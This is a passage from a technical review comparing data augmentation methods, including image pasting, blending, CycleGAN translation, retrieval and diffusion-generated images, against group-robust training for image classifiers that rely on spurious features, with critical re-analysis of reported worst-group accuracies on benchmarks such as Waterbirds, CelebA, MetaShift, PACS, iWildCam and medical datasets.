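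Step 3 is supposed to keep the bird, but a network that relies on the background would keep the water instead. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore try treating the kept part as the object and as the shortcut, and choose the option with the higher worst-group validation accuracy. This means the method needs group labels for validation but not for training. The kept part was the object on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, and the shortcut only on Dominoes, which stacks a digit on a photograph.

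The table shows worst-group accuracy. The DDB row comes from Yazdan Parast and colleagues and the rest from the *Decompose-and-Compose* paper:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift, shelf version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB (diffusion model) | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

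Decompose-and-Compose, which cuts and pastes real images, achieves most of the diffusion model's gain on MetaShift, where diffusion models seemed to have a clear advantage. It beats DFR by 5.5 points, about two thirds of DDB's 8.4-point lead. Relative to the 67.0% that ERM gets in the DDB paper, Decompose-and-Compose gains 11.3 points, or 80% of DDB's 14.2-point gain. When each method is compared with the ERM baseline in its own paper, Decompose-and-Compose gains more than DDB (17.0 points against 14.2).

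The remaining 2.9 points between the two methods amount to about six photographs, and each score has a test-set standard error of nearly three points. The gap may also come from the training rather than the images, because DDB retrains the whole network, whereas Decompose-and-Compose changes only the last layer. Training the whole network on the pasted images would show how much the more realistic pictures improve accuracy.

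Using a diffusion model to replace the background and then training contrastively gets 81.7% on the same task, 3.4 points above cutting and pasting. SAGE gets 79.1%, less than one point above cutting and pasting, but it uses no group labels.

The DFR baseline on MetaShift appears in several papers but probably comes from a single experiment. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues ran DFR three times and reported 72.8%, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues copied. The papers on SAGE and background randomisation list the same figure, probably from the same source. An unlucky choice of settings in that experiment would make every later method look better by comparison.

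On Waterbirds, models trained with cut-and-pasted images classify four or five fewer birds correctly than those trained with DDB. The dataset favors cutting and pasting, because its own images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. But the method's masks are rough and its images have visible holes, so photographic realism doesn't seem to matter much for this task.

CelebA suits the method less well. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues explain that hair volume is also linked to hair colour in this dataset. Pasting a woman's blond hair onto a man's picture transfers its volume along with its colour, so part of the spurious correlation remains. Much of the gain over ERM probably comes from retraining the last layer on class-balanced data. LaBonte and colleagues got 74.1% from class-balanced retraining on held-out training images alone, which leaves about eight points to attribute to the pasted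 images.

### Blending images

LISA doesn't cut images apart. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, blend whole images and their labels, as Mixup does:

x_mix = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

y_mix = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Unlike Mixup, LISA chooses the pairs by one of two rules. The first pairs images of the same class with different spurious attributes, such as a gull at sea and a gull in a forest. The label stays "waterbird" however much water is visible. The second pairs images with the same attribute from different classes, such as a gull and a woodpecker, both in forests. The label then changes with λ while the background stays a forest, so the background doesn't help the network predict the label. On Waterbirds and CelebA, LISA uses each rule half the time. Both rules require group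 labels for the training images.

The pairing also rebalances the data. Under the first rule, every landbird on land gets a landbird on water as its partner, and the reverse. If λ averages one half, the blended landbirds are on average half on land and half on water, although 95% of the originals are on land. LISA therefore includes a form of group resampling, and the fair comparison is with methods that also give small groups more weight. Yao and colleagues ran several:

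| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Upweighting small groups | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Upweighting, Mixup on random pairs | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Upweighting, Mixup within each group | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% |

LISA beats ERM in worst-group accuracy by 25.5 points on Waterbirds and 41.5 on CelebA. It beats the best version of upweighting on each dataset by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, or about eight images of waterbirds and two of blond men. It is slightly worse than GroupDRO on Waterbirds and slightly better on CelebA. Choosing the pairs carefully may help a little, but upweighting explains nearly all of the gain.

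Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues took LISA's 59.8% on MetaShift from the paper on DISC. Yao and colleagues, who introduced LISA, report 54.2%, against 52.1% for ERM, and may have used a different version of the dataset. They also varied the distance between the training and test contexts, and LISA's lead over ERM grew from 1.2 points at the smallest distance to 4.3 at the largest.

These gains are much smaller than those from cutting and pasting, possibly because of the pairing rules. On MetaShift, Yao and colleagues used only the first rule, which blends cats with cats, so the blended images can only show surroundings in which the training set already has cats. Decompose-and-Compose cuts a cat out of a sofa image and pastes it into a dog's surroundings, which creates a combination that the training set lacks.

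Neither method can add a species that is missing from the training set.

### Translating images between groups

Before diffusion models became common, *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) used an older kind of generator, a CycleGAN, for a similar purpose. A CycleGAN learns to translate images between two collections, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, without matching pairs. It trains one network for each direction and other networks to check whether the results look like real members of the target collection. A further loss penalizes differences between the original image and the result of translating it there and back.

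Their method, CAMEL, trains a CycleGAN for each class and translates every training image into both backgrounds. The classifier should then make the same prediction for both versions. If f_land and f_water are its predicted probabilities and m is their average, the main consistency loss is

L_s = ½ · KL(f_land ‖ m) + ½ · KL(f_water ‖ m)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the classifier gives a gull a 90% chance of being a waterbird on water and 30% on land. The loss is 0.205. If it gives 90% and 80%, the loss falls to 0.010. A second term compares the prediction for the original image with m. CAMEL adds the average of the two terms, multiplied by a constant λ, to a version of GroupDRO called SGDRO, which averages the loss of the worst group in each class.

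Goel and colleagues prove that the consistency loss and the CycleGAN's loss together limit how much the prediction for a given bird can depend on the background. However, the strength of this guarantee depends on the quality of the translations. *RealPatch* (Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, 2022) shows with examples from Waterbirds that the CycleGAN often removes the bird when it translates from land to water.

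RealPatch replaces the translated image with a real one, chosen by statistical matching, a technique that researchers use to compare treated and untreated patients who are otherwise alike:

1. Compute each image's features with a pretrained network.
2. Estimate from the features how likely the image is to have a given spurious attribute, such as a water background.
3. Leave out images for which this probability is extreme, for example below 10% or above 90%.
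4. Pair each remaining image with the one closest to it in features among those with the other attribute.
5. Train with SGDRO and a consistency loss on the pairs.

Step 3 improves the matches considerably, but it probably removes many of the images with the most obvious backgrounds, which the classifier would learn the most from. Matching also ignores the class. In CelebA, the pairs often but not always share a hair colour, so the consistency loss sometimes pushes the classifier to treat a blond and a dark-haired person alike.

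Both papers measured worst-group accuracy over three runs:

| Method | Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues | Waterbirds, Romiti and colleagues | CelebA, Goel and colleagues | CelebA, Romiti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.7 ± 2.4 | 66.9 ± 3.8 | 62.2 ± 6.8 | 55.3 ± 0.7 |
| GroupDRO | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 1.2 | 82.2 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 19.0 |
| SGDRO | – | 83.1 ± 3.7 | – | 83.0 ± 1.4 |
| CAMEL | 89.1 ± 0.4 | 76.8 ± 18.0 | 83.9 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 3.9 |
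| RealPatch | – | 84.4 ± 2.5 | – | 84.8 ± 0.9 |

These older scores aren't comparable with the usual ones. Both papers discard most of the non-blond women in CelebA, keeping 4,054 of 71,629, which makes gender a much stronger clue to hair color. On Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues keep the full picture instead of cropping its edges, so more of the misleading background remains. This may be one reason their GroupDRO gets 83.8% instead of the original 91.4%.

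Goel and colleagues reported that CAMEL beats GroupDRO by 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on CelebA. Romiti and colleagues reran CAMEL with the original code and scored 12 points lower on Waterbirds. They used a new random split of the data for each run, whereas Goel and colleagues kept the standard split and changed only the seed. The rerun had a standard deviation of 18 points over three runs, so at least one run probably failed badly and the average is a poor guide to a typical run.

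RealPatch's lead of 7.6 points over the rerun of CAMEL on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that real images work better than translated ones. Its lead over SGDRO, which uses no pairs at all, is 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CelebA. RealPatch also had more chances to find good settings on these two datasets, because its search combined every setting tried for SGDRO with several strengths of the consistency loss. On a set of camera-trap photographs with 2,005 training images, which Romiti and colleagues considered too few to train a CycleGAN, RealPatch got 76.7 ± 3.2% and SGDRO got 75.5 ± 3.6%.

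### Did the translated images matter?

Goel and colleagues ran some of the controls that later papers on diffusion models leave out. When they added the CycleGAN's images to ERM training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.9%. The full method reaches 89.1%, so about three quarters of its gain over ERM alone depends on the training objective. ERM training with images from two other generators reached 63.1% and 73.1%.

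They also replaced the CycleGAN with ordinary augmentation, such as rotations, flips, colour changes and Mixup, and kept the consistency loss. The strength λ of that loss made a large difference to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Second version of each image | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real image from the class, unmatched | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
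| CycleGAN translation | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Both translation and ordinary augmentation | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

Translation beats ordinary augmentation by ten points at λ = 200, but by only half a point when each method uses its best λ. Goel and colleagues interpret the results as support for their theory, which predicts that translated images tolerate a stronger consistency loss. The table fits that prediction, but it doesn't show that reaching about 89% requires a generator.

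The unmatched real pairs do badly, but this doesn't rule out real images for consistency training. RealPatch matched its pairs and chose a λ of 1 on Waterbirds, far below the smallest value in the table. At that strength the pairs seem to do little harm and may help slightly.

### The skin-cancer result

CAMEL's most striking result is on ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion photographs. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured bandage next to them and none of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means "benign". Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with ERM, 65.0% with GroupDRO and 77.5% with CAMEL. Goel and colleagues report an 11.7-point improvement over GroupDRO, but their table shows improvements of 12.5 points over GroupDRO and 11.9 over ERM.

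The gain may be mostly a shift in the decision threshold. The paper reports the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant lesion a higher cancer score than a random benign one. It is 92.5% for both ERM and CAMEL, so CAMEL does not rank the lesions better overall. Benign lesions outnumber malignant ones by eight to one in the training set, which makes ERM more likely to call doubtful lesions benign. Lowering ERM's threshold would also have found more cancers and raised more false alarms, but the paper doesn't compare CAMEL with ERM at a lower threshold.

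An appendix lists these same scores as validation results, which leaves some doubt about which images they come from. If that label is right, Goel and colleagues chose their settings using the same images on which they report scores.

The score also leaves out malignant lesions with bandages, the group that matters most for the shortcut. The dataset has none in training, validation or testing, so the worst group is the worst of only three. CAMEL translates only the benign images, adding and removing bandages. To check for the shortcut, Goel and colleagues cut bandages out of benign photographs and pasted them onto malignant ones. They used these images to show that CAMEL focuses on the lesion instead of the bandage, but did not report accuracy on them.

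### Searching for real photographs

Pasting, blending and matching use only images from the training set. Retrieval adds new photographs from a large outside collection, which makes it the closest alternative to a pretrained generator. A researcher who wants images of waterbirds on land could search Stable Diffusion's training images instead of generating new ones.

Two studies compared generated images with real ones. *Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation* (Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) compared extra training images generated in several ways with photographs retrieved by a simple nearest-neighbour search of the diffusion model's own training data. Adapting the generator to the target dataset worked better than using plain prompts, but the retrieved photographs gave higher accuracy still.

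In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng, Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers either on images generated by Stable Diffusion or on photographs retrieved from LAION-2B, the web dataset used to train it. Generated images helped on some tasks, but retrieved ones always did at least as well. They attribute part of the gap to visible flaws in the generated images and to errors in the details that distinguish the classes.

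Both studies measured ordinary classification accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, so they don't settle the question for rare groups. A search for "waterbird on land" may mostly return waterbirds on water, just as Stable Diffusion put water in more than half of its images for such a prompt. But a huge collection can contain many examples of a rare combination. If one in 10,000 of two billion pictures showed a waterbird, and one in 100 of those birds were on land, the collection would contain 2,000 such pictures, compared with 56 in the training set.

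Better generators could also change the result. Both comparisons used versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old, and a model that follows prompts more closely should make fewer wrong images. A useful test would add retrieved images of waterbirds on land to one copy of a training set and the same number of newly generated ones to another. It would then train a model on each, refit both last layers on the same balanced real images, and compare worst-group accuracy.

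Retrieval can't help when no available collection contains the rare combination. ISIC, for example, has no malignant lesions with bandages. An image editor could add the bandages, but the pasted test images show that cutting and pasting works as well. Generation is easier to justify when the attribute isn't a separate object. In CelebA, for example, hair colour can't be cut apart from hair volume.

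Privacy is the other obstacle. A hospital may be unable to search another hospital's scans, and public web images may contain nothing similar. A generator trained only on public images would have the same gap, so someone would have to adapt it to private images first. CAMEL's CycleGAN for ISIC trained on 100 benign images with bandages and 100 without, so a narrow edit like adding a bandage may not need many images, but generating a convincing example of a rare disease is much harder.

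## Results when place, style or context changes

In the shelf version of MetaShift, no training image shows the context of the test images. Whole families of benchmarks work this way. For example, a classifier is trained on photographs and tested on sketches, or trained on pictures from some wildlife cameras and tested on pictures from others.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, call it a domain shift when the test images come from environments, such as camera locations, that are missing from the training data. In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data instead contain the same groups in different proportions, as in Waterbirds.

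Under a domain shift, group reweighting has no training examples from the new domain to upweight, and GroupDRO can only shift weight among the training environments. Shifting that weight might still make a network rely less on surroundings in general, but Qiao and Low find no clear evidence on real benchmarks that GroupDRO and similar methods beat ERM. The more important baselines for generated images here are ordinary augmentation and better pretraining.

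### The suites and their scores

PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. OfficeHome has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs. NICO++ varies the context instead of the style, with 60 classes in autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. iWildCam has pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and its test pictures come from cameras in places that are not in the training set.

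Four studies from 2021 to 2023 cover most of the older evidence. They are Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, and Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*. The table adds the fox-and-wolf experiment of Yadav and colleagues from 2026:

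| Study | Data | Generator | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | iWildCam and five other datasets | CycleGAN | Average accuracy |
| Yuan and colleagues | PACS, OfficeHome, NICO++, DomainNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average accuracy |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Seven classes from iWildCam | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy |
| Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | NICO++ | Latent diffusion model | Worst-group accuracy |
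| Yadav and colleagues | Two classes from NICO++ | FLUX.1-Fill | Worst-group accuracy |

The full version of iWildCam normally uses macro F1, which averages each class's F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, so rare animals count as much as common ones. It doesn't measure how well a classifier does at its worst location.

An average can change which method looks safer. Yuan and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-L, a large image network, on one PACS style at a time and tested it on the other three. They list all twelve pairs of training and test style, which makes it possible to work out the worst cases:

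| Method | Average of all pairs | Average of the worst test style for each training style | Worst single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.4% | 59.3% | 40.8% |
| L2D | 80.3% | 72.7% | 66.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, minimal prompts | 84.8% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, handwritten prompts | 86.1% | 80.1% | 77.4% |

L2D trains its own generator to diversify the training images. Stable Diffusion with minimal prompts, such as "a sketch of an elephant", scores 4.5 points higher than L2D on average but 2.8 points lower on the worst pair. The handwritten prompts do best on all three measures.

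### Learned augmentation beside resampling and pretraining

Wiles and colleagues ran the broadest and oldest comparison, training more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, four of which are simple sets of shapes and objects. They searched over settings for every method and used five seeds. Each dataset has a label, such as shape, and another attribute, such as colour, and the researchers varied how the two occur together in training.

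Their framework shows where reweighting stops and generation begins. The training distribution with generated images is

p_aug = (1 − α) · p_reweight + α · p̂(x | attributes) · p(attributes)

where α is the share of generated images and p̂ is the generator. The first term resamples real images with weights p / p_train. If an attribute value never occurs in training, p_train is zero and only the second term can supply it, provided that the generator can draw it.

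Wiles and colleagues generated images with a CycleGAN, as in CAMEL, but without CAMEL's robust training objective. The ordinary networks were already trained with rare combinations sampled more often, so the gains over them should come mostly from the translated images rather than from resampling. JTT, which upweights the images that a first network gets wrong, did not consistently beat these networks. Wiles and colleagues did not run GroupDRO.

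When label and attribute were correlated in training but some images did not follow the correlation, CycleGAN was the most consistent of the 19 methods. This is probably the best evidence for generation over reweighting from a study that tuned every method in the same way. A large caveat is that ImageNet pretraining was one of the 19 methods, and the others, including CycleGAN, used networks trained from scratch. The usual classifiers for Waterbirds and CelebA are pretrained, which leaves less for generated images to improve.

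When some attribute values were missing from training, pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation did best overall, and CycleGAN helped less than pretraining. A CycleGAN trained on the available images can't learn to generate a colour missing from those images, so any gain must come from greater variety among the known colours.

The ranking of methods also changed with the data. On iWildCam with unseen locations, a vision transformer and a simple network without any image-specific structure did better than pretraining. Difficulty also depended on which label was being predicted. On one dataset of coloured shapes, every method could identify the colour of an unseen shape, but identifying the shape in an unseen colour was much harder.

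### What happens when the prompt doesn't name the test style?

Stable Diffusion can draw styles and places that are missing from the training set, so someone who wants a classifier for sketches can prompt it for sketches. The generated images may help because they add variety to the training data or because they resemble the test domain. Variety should help even with a camera in an unknown place, whereas resemblance to the test domain helps only if someone knows that domain in advance.

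Yuan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, ran an experiment that separates the two. They used SDEdit, which adds noise to a real image and then removes it under the guidance of a new prompt. By default, they turned each training image into every other style in the suite. In the control, they left out the style on which they were about to test. For PACS, with a ResNet-50 and one training style at a time, the average test accuracies were:

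| Training style | ERM | Edits, test style left out | Edits, test style included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Photo | 48.8% | 57.5% | 62.9% |
| Sketch | 50.9% | 80.6% | 73.8% |
| Cartoon | 73.7% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Average | 62.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |

Leaving out the test style reduces the average gain from 14.5 points to 14.1, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that a precise description of the test domain isn't necessary. However, the effect varies widely with the training data. Leaving out the test style lowers accuracy by 5.4 points, or 38% of the gain, when the training data are photographs, the most common case in practice, but raises it by 6.8 points when they are sketches.

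The size of the harm from images in the right style is hard to explain. The table has no ± values, and a reversal this large suggests that scores could vary by several points between runs. Without the sketch row, about three quarters of the gain remains, which seems a safer estimate than the 97% in the average and still favours variety as the main explanation.

On NICO++, the edits raise accuracy only slightly, from 69.95% to 71.12%. The control, which leaves out the test context, reaches 70.90%. Mixup, which only blends training images, reaches 70.63%. The 0.27-point gap between Mixup and the control is smaller than the test-set standard error of about 0.4 points. Longer prompts from a language model reach 73.69%, but they start from the name of the test context and have no matching control.

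The largest gains have none either. When Stable Diffusion generates images from text alone instead of editing real ones, PACS accuracy reaches 83.7%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, accuracy rises from 25.3% with ERM to 40.8%. Almost half of this improvement comes from networks whose real training images are all quick doodles. Their accuracy rises from 6.9% to 48.4% when generated images in the test styles are added, so the generated images have largely replaced the real ones as training data.

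### ALIA and the wildlife cameras

ALIA, the method of Dunlap and colleagues, writes its own prompts:

1. A captioning model describes the images.
2. GPT-4 condenses 200 captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that mention no class, such as "near a large body of water in the middle of a field".
3. Stable Diffusion edits the training images to match each description.
4. CLIP discards edits that no longer show the right kind of subject.
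5. A classifier trained on the real images discards edits about which it is very confident, because they have either barely changed or turned into another class.

The captions come from the training images on Waterbirds and the bird-species dataset CUB, but on iWildCam they come from animal-free pictures of the test locations. Dunlap and colleagues say this may partly explain why ALIA did better there than extra real photographs, which came from other locations.

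They trained on 6,052 images and tested on 8,483 from two new locations, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and three seeds:

| Added to the training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% |
| RandAugment (random colour and shape changes) | 73.0% |
| Real photographs from other locations | 74.1% |
| Images generated from text alone | 75.6% |
| CutMix (patches swapped between training images) | 77.6% |
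| Edits with the prompt "in the wild" | 79.9 ± 4.2% |
| Edits with descriptions of the test locations | 82.6 ± 2.2% |
| The same edits after filtering (ALIA) | 84.9 ± 1.9% |

In the last three rows, editing with a generic prompt accounts for 12.4 points of the 17.4-point gain, descriptions of the test locations add 2.7, and filtering adds 2.3. If the ± figures are standard deviations over seeds, the 2.7-point gain from the descriptions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the descriptions may have no effect. The generic edits, which use no knowledge of the test locations, beat CutMix by 2.4 points.

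The editing tool made a bigger difference than the prompts. With InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written editing instructions, the same descriptions gave 76.2 ± 4.8%, below CutMix.

The test covers only two new locations, so it can't show how much the score would change with two other cameras, even though 8,483 photographs make the score look precise. The mix of animals also changes. Impalas appear in 16% of the training images and 54% of the test images, while images without animals fall from 37% to 1.5%. Part of any gain in plain accuracy could therefore come from the classifier predicting "empty" less often. Dunlap and colleagues' code includes class weights for the loss, which may already correct for some of this.

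The main text describes tuning learning rate and weight decay for each method, but according to the appendix, every method used the settings chosen for the baseline. If the appendix is right, the baseline had an advantage, and ALIA's reported lead could be slightly too small.

Dunlap and colleagues also found a bug in how they saved their models and reran the experiments. In the new runs, traditional augmentation beat ALIA on CUB, and images generated from text alone beat it on a dataset of aeroplanes. They replaced the aeroplane dataset with Waterbirds because of problems with the data. The figures above come from the corrected version.

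Dunlap and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment comes closer to a fair test of automatic prompts. They removed all minority images from training, leaving 874 landbirds on land and 265 waterbirds on water. A generic prompt gave a class-balanced accuracy of 63.6%, and descriptions from the training captions gave 70.2%. These captions mention both forests and lakes, so ALIA could put each kind of bird in surroundings where the training set showed only the other kind. The 6.6-point gain required no knowledge of the test images. They acknowledge, however, that the final score of 71.4% is far below the state of the art.

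### A stricter control

Even the PACS control gives something away. Whoever asks for cartoons and paintings but not sketches still knows that the benchmark varies the style and not, say, the camera angle. The control also has two new styles instead of three, so any drop combines the loss of the test style with some loss of variety. A cleaner experiment would compare four training sets:

1. Real images only.
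2. Real images plus edits whose prompts name the class and the original setting.
3. Real images plus edits with new settings that someone thought of after seeing only the training images.
4. Real images plus edits that name the test domain.

The last three sets would have the same number of generated images and use the same filter. Comparing the second and third would measure the effect of variety, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the value of naming the test domain. Researchers would have to fix the prompts and editing strength before looking at any test results. A language model would be a poor substitute for the uninformed person in the third set, because it may have been trained on text about PACS and suggest exactly its four styles.

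Naming the test domain is fair if the user really knows it. A park ranger, for example, knows where the next camera will stand and can photograph the spot in advance. But the baselines should then get the same knowledge. One could cut animals out of the training images and paste them onto ALIA's empty photographs of the test locations. Dunlap and colleagues don't try this, so we can't tell from their results whether a diffusion model is needed to make use of those photographs.

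Comparisons with later methods have the same problem. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) reports better results than ALIA, but its method both refines prompts using feedback from the classifier and steers the images towards a particular test distribution. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the feedback and how much from targeting the test distribution.

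### Where simpler methods do as well

On CUB, where the training and test images come from the same source, plain training got 69.2%, RandAugment got 72.9%, and ALIA got 72.2% or 72.7% (the paper reports both). ALIA's gain peaked at 1,000 added images and then shrank. CUB's validation and test sets were identical, so all these scores may be a little too high.

Simple augmentation also beats generated images when a few lines of code can imitate the change. Yuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on versions with blur, noise and other damage. Training with images generated by SDEdit gave 75.1% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for Mixup and 78.6% for PixMix, which mixes images with fractals.

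On their test of background bias, simple augmentation does about as well as generation, although the chosen score obscures this. The score measures how much accuracy falls when an object's background comes from a random class rather than its own. Images generated from text alone give the smallest drop, 6.2 points compared with 12.5 for ERM, but their accuracy on random backgrounds is lower than ERM's (69.6% against 73.5%), and the drop is small because accuracy on matching backgrounds fell even more. On random backgrounds, the simple augmentation method PixMix gets 79.8% and the best generative method in the same comparison gets 78.9%. In a separate experiment, Stable Diffusion repainted only the background, using exact masks of the object, and reached 80.6%, but its lead over PixMix is smaller than the test-set standard error.

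On PACS, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ConvNeXt-L raises ERM accuracy from 62.0% to 69.4%, about half of the gain from adding SDEdit images to ResNet-50. Generated images still help ConvNeXt-L, but with minimal prompts their lead over L2D shrinks from 7.5 to 4.5 points. Training on more real styles reduces the gain further. When Yuan and colleagues trained on three PACS styles and tested on the fourth, edited images raised accuracy from 81.6% to 86.9%, a gain of 5.3 points instead of about 15. They write that all four test styles improved, but accuracy on photos fell slightly in their results, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

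Retrieval does well when the missing domain is common on the web. Pictures found in Stable Diffusion's training data gave 70.1% on OfficeHome, compared with 67.6% for images generated from the same kind of prompt. On PACS, the two were within a point of each other. The result changed when Yuan and colleagues used a subset of CelebA and reversed the usual link between gender and hair colour in the test set:

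| Training images | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|
| Real only | 77.2% |
| With retrieved photographs | 77.9% |
| With edited images (SDEdit) | 86.6% |
| With images generated from text alone | 90.0% |

The generator clearly beats retrieval here, which suggests that retrieval is less useful for rare combinations than for common styles. There is no reweighting baseline, and it isn't obvious whether one would have had enough data. ERM misclassifies only 0.56% of test images with the usual skew, but 22.8% when the link is reversed. If it misclassifies people who break the link about as often in both tests, they make up at most 2.5% of the skewed data, or about 120 of the 5,000 training images. Refitting the last layer with that many could recover much of the gain, but it would be impossible if the training set had none.

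### Generating what the classifier finds difficult

NICO++ can also test rare groups, if some combinations of class and context have few training images instead of none. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues use it this way. They train a classifier f on the real images and let it influence each step of generation. A diffusion model normally follows a gradient towards likely images of class y, and they add a third term:

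∇ log p(x) + γ · ∇ log p(y | x) + ω · ∇ C(x, y, f)

C measures how useful image x would be for training. One version uses the classifier's loss. If the classifier f gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a fox in snow and 0.3 for a fox in dim light, the losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so the third term pushes the image towards dim light. The other versions use the classifier's uncertainty or the image's distance from typical examples of its class.

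An image can also become difficult by looking less like a fox. The second term is supposed to prevent this, and the method only works if γ and ω are balanced. ConfiG addresses the same problem by using a second network to confirm the class. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also start each image from both a text prompt and a random real image of the class, which keeps the results close to the dataset. The prompt contains the class label, so the method can discover a difficult context without anyone naming it.

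"Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification" reports a gain of more than 5 points in worst-group accuracy on NICO++. The generated images also balance the training set, so this gain includes the effect of balancing. Generating the same number of images per group with the feedback turned off (ω = 0) would isolate the effect of the feedback. Comparing against a baseline that resamples the real images to the same balance, and is tuned equally well, would isolate the effect of generation.

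More recent work has not closed this gap. In *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI*, Rahat (2025) cuts out the subject of each photograph, generates new backgrounds from a language model's descriptions, and puts the subject back in a new position or at a new size. Rahat reports accuracy gains over baseline models of 15.6% on familiar kinds of data and 23.5% on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar test sets Rahat lists contain only 511 and 102 images. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on the smaller set would be 4.5 points.

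The fox-and-wolf task of Yadav and colleagues is the clearest direct comparison with group-robust training on any of these suites, and generated backgrounds only tied with DFR there. DFR fitted its last layer on validation images from the new contexts, so the tie doesn't show how the two methods would compare in a place with no photographs. PACS would be a good test of this, with real images in three styles for training and the fourth style held out. GroupDRO could balance the three training styles, the generator could add other styles without being prompted for the fourth, and both methods could use the same validation images from the training styles.

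## Results on medical images

A disease classifier can fail in the same way as a bird classifier. Hospitals differ in their scanners, how they stain tissue and how ill their patients are, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. It can also rely on a visible pacemaker or on signs of the patient's age, sex or race.

Medical studies rarely report worst-group accuracy. They more often report sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the classifier finds, or AUROC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC can only be calculated for a group with both sick and healthy patients, so a group in these studies is usually everyone who shares an attribute, such as all women, rather than those who also share a diagnosis.

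Measuring AUROC within such groups can hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier raises every man's disease score by the same amount. The ranking within each sex stays the same, so neither group's AUROC changes. But with one threshold for everyone, the classifier now finds a smaller share of the sick women than of the sick men, which measuring sensitivity in each group would reveal.

### How a gap can close

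Many medical studies report the gap between the best and worst group. Here is an invented test with 100 sick women and 100 sick men:

| Classifier | Sick women found | Sick men found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 90 | 12 points |
| Smaller gap | 77 | 79 | 2 points |
| Larger gap | 83 | 96 | 13 points |

The classifier with the smallest gap misses 12 more patients than the original and helps neither group, while the one with the largest gap finds 11 more, five of them women.

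Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off group gets worse. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) cite earlier evidence that large image networks usually reach equality this way. They suggest judging diagnosis by the worst group's performance and reserving equality between groups as the standard for allocating scarce resources, such as intensive care beds.

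Small groups make gaps unreliable too. If five of 30 patients are sick and the true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.13. With ten times as many patients, it is still 0.04. Noise also widens the measured gap between the best and worst groups on average, because chance partly determines which groups score highest and lowest.

### Group-robust training without generated images

Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms, including resampling and GroupDRO. Their ten datasets range from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, with patients grouped by age, sex, race or skin type. No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUROC, the gap between groups or overall AUROC. The result was the same when they tested on data from another hospital or scanner.

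These results look very different from those on Waterbirds and CelebA, for several possible reasons. Zong and colleagues chose the settings of every algorithm by worst-group validation AUROC, which made ERM a stronger baseline. Compared with choosing by overall performance, this significantly raised ERM's worst-group AUROC without a significant loss overall. AUROC within a group also ignores any shift in scores between groups, and correcting that shift may be part of what reweighting does. Medical data also have problems that reweighting can't fix, such as wrong labels and diseases that are harder to see in some patients.

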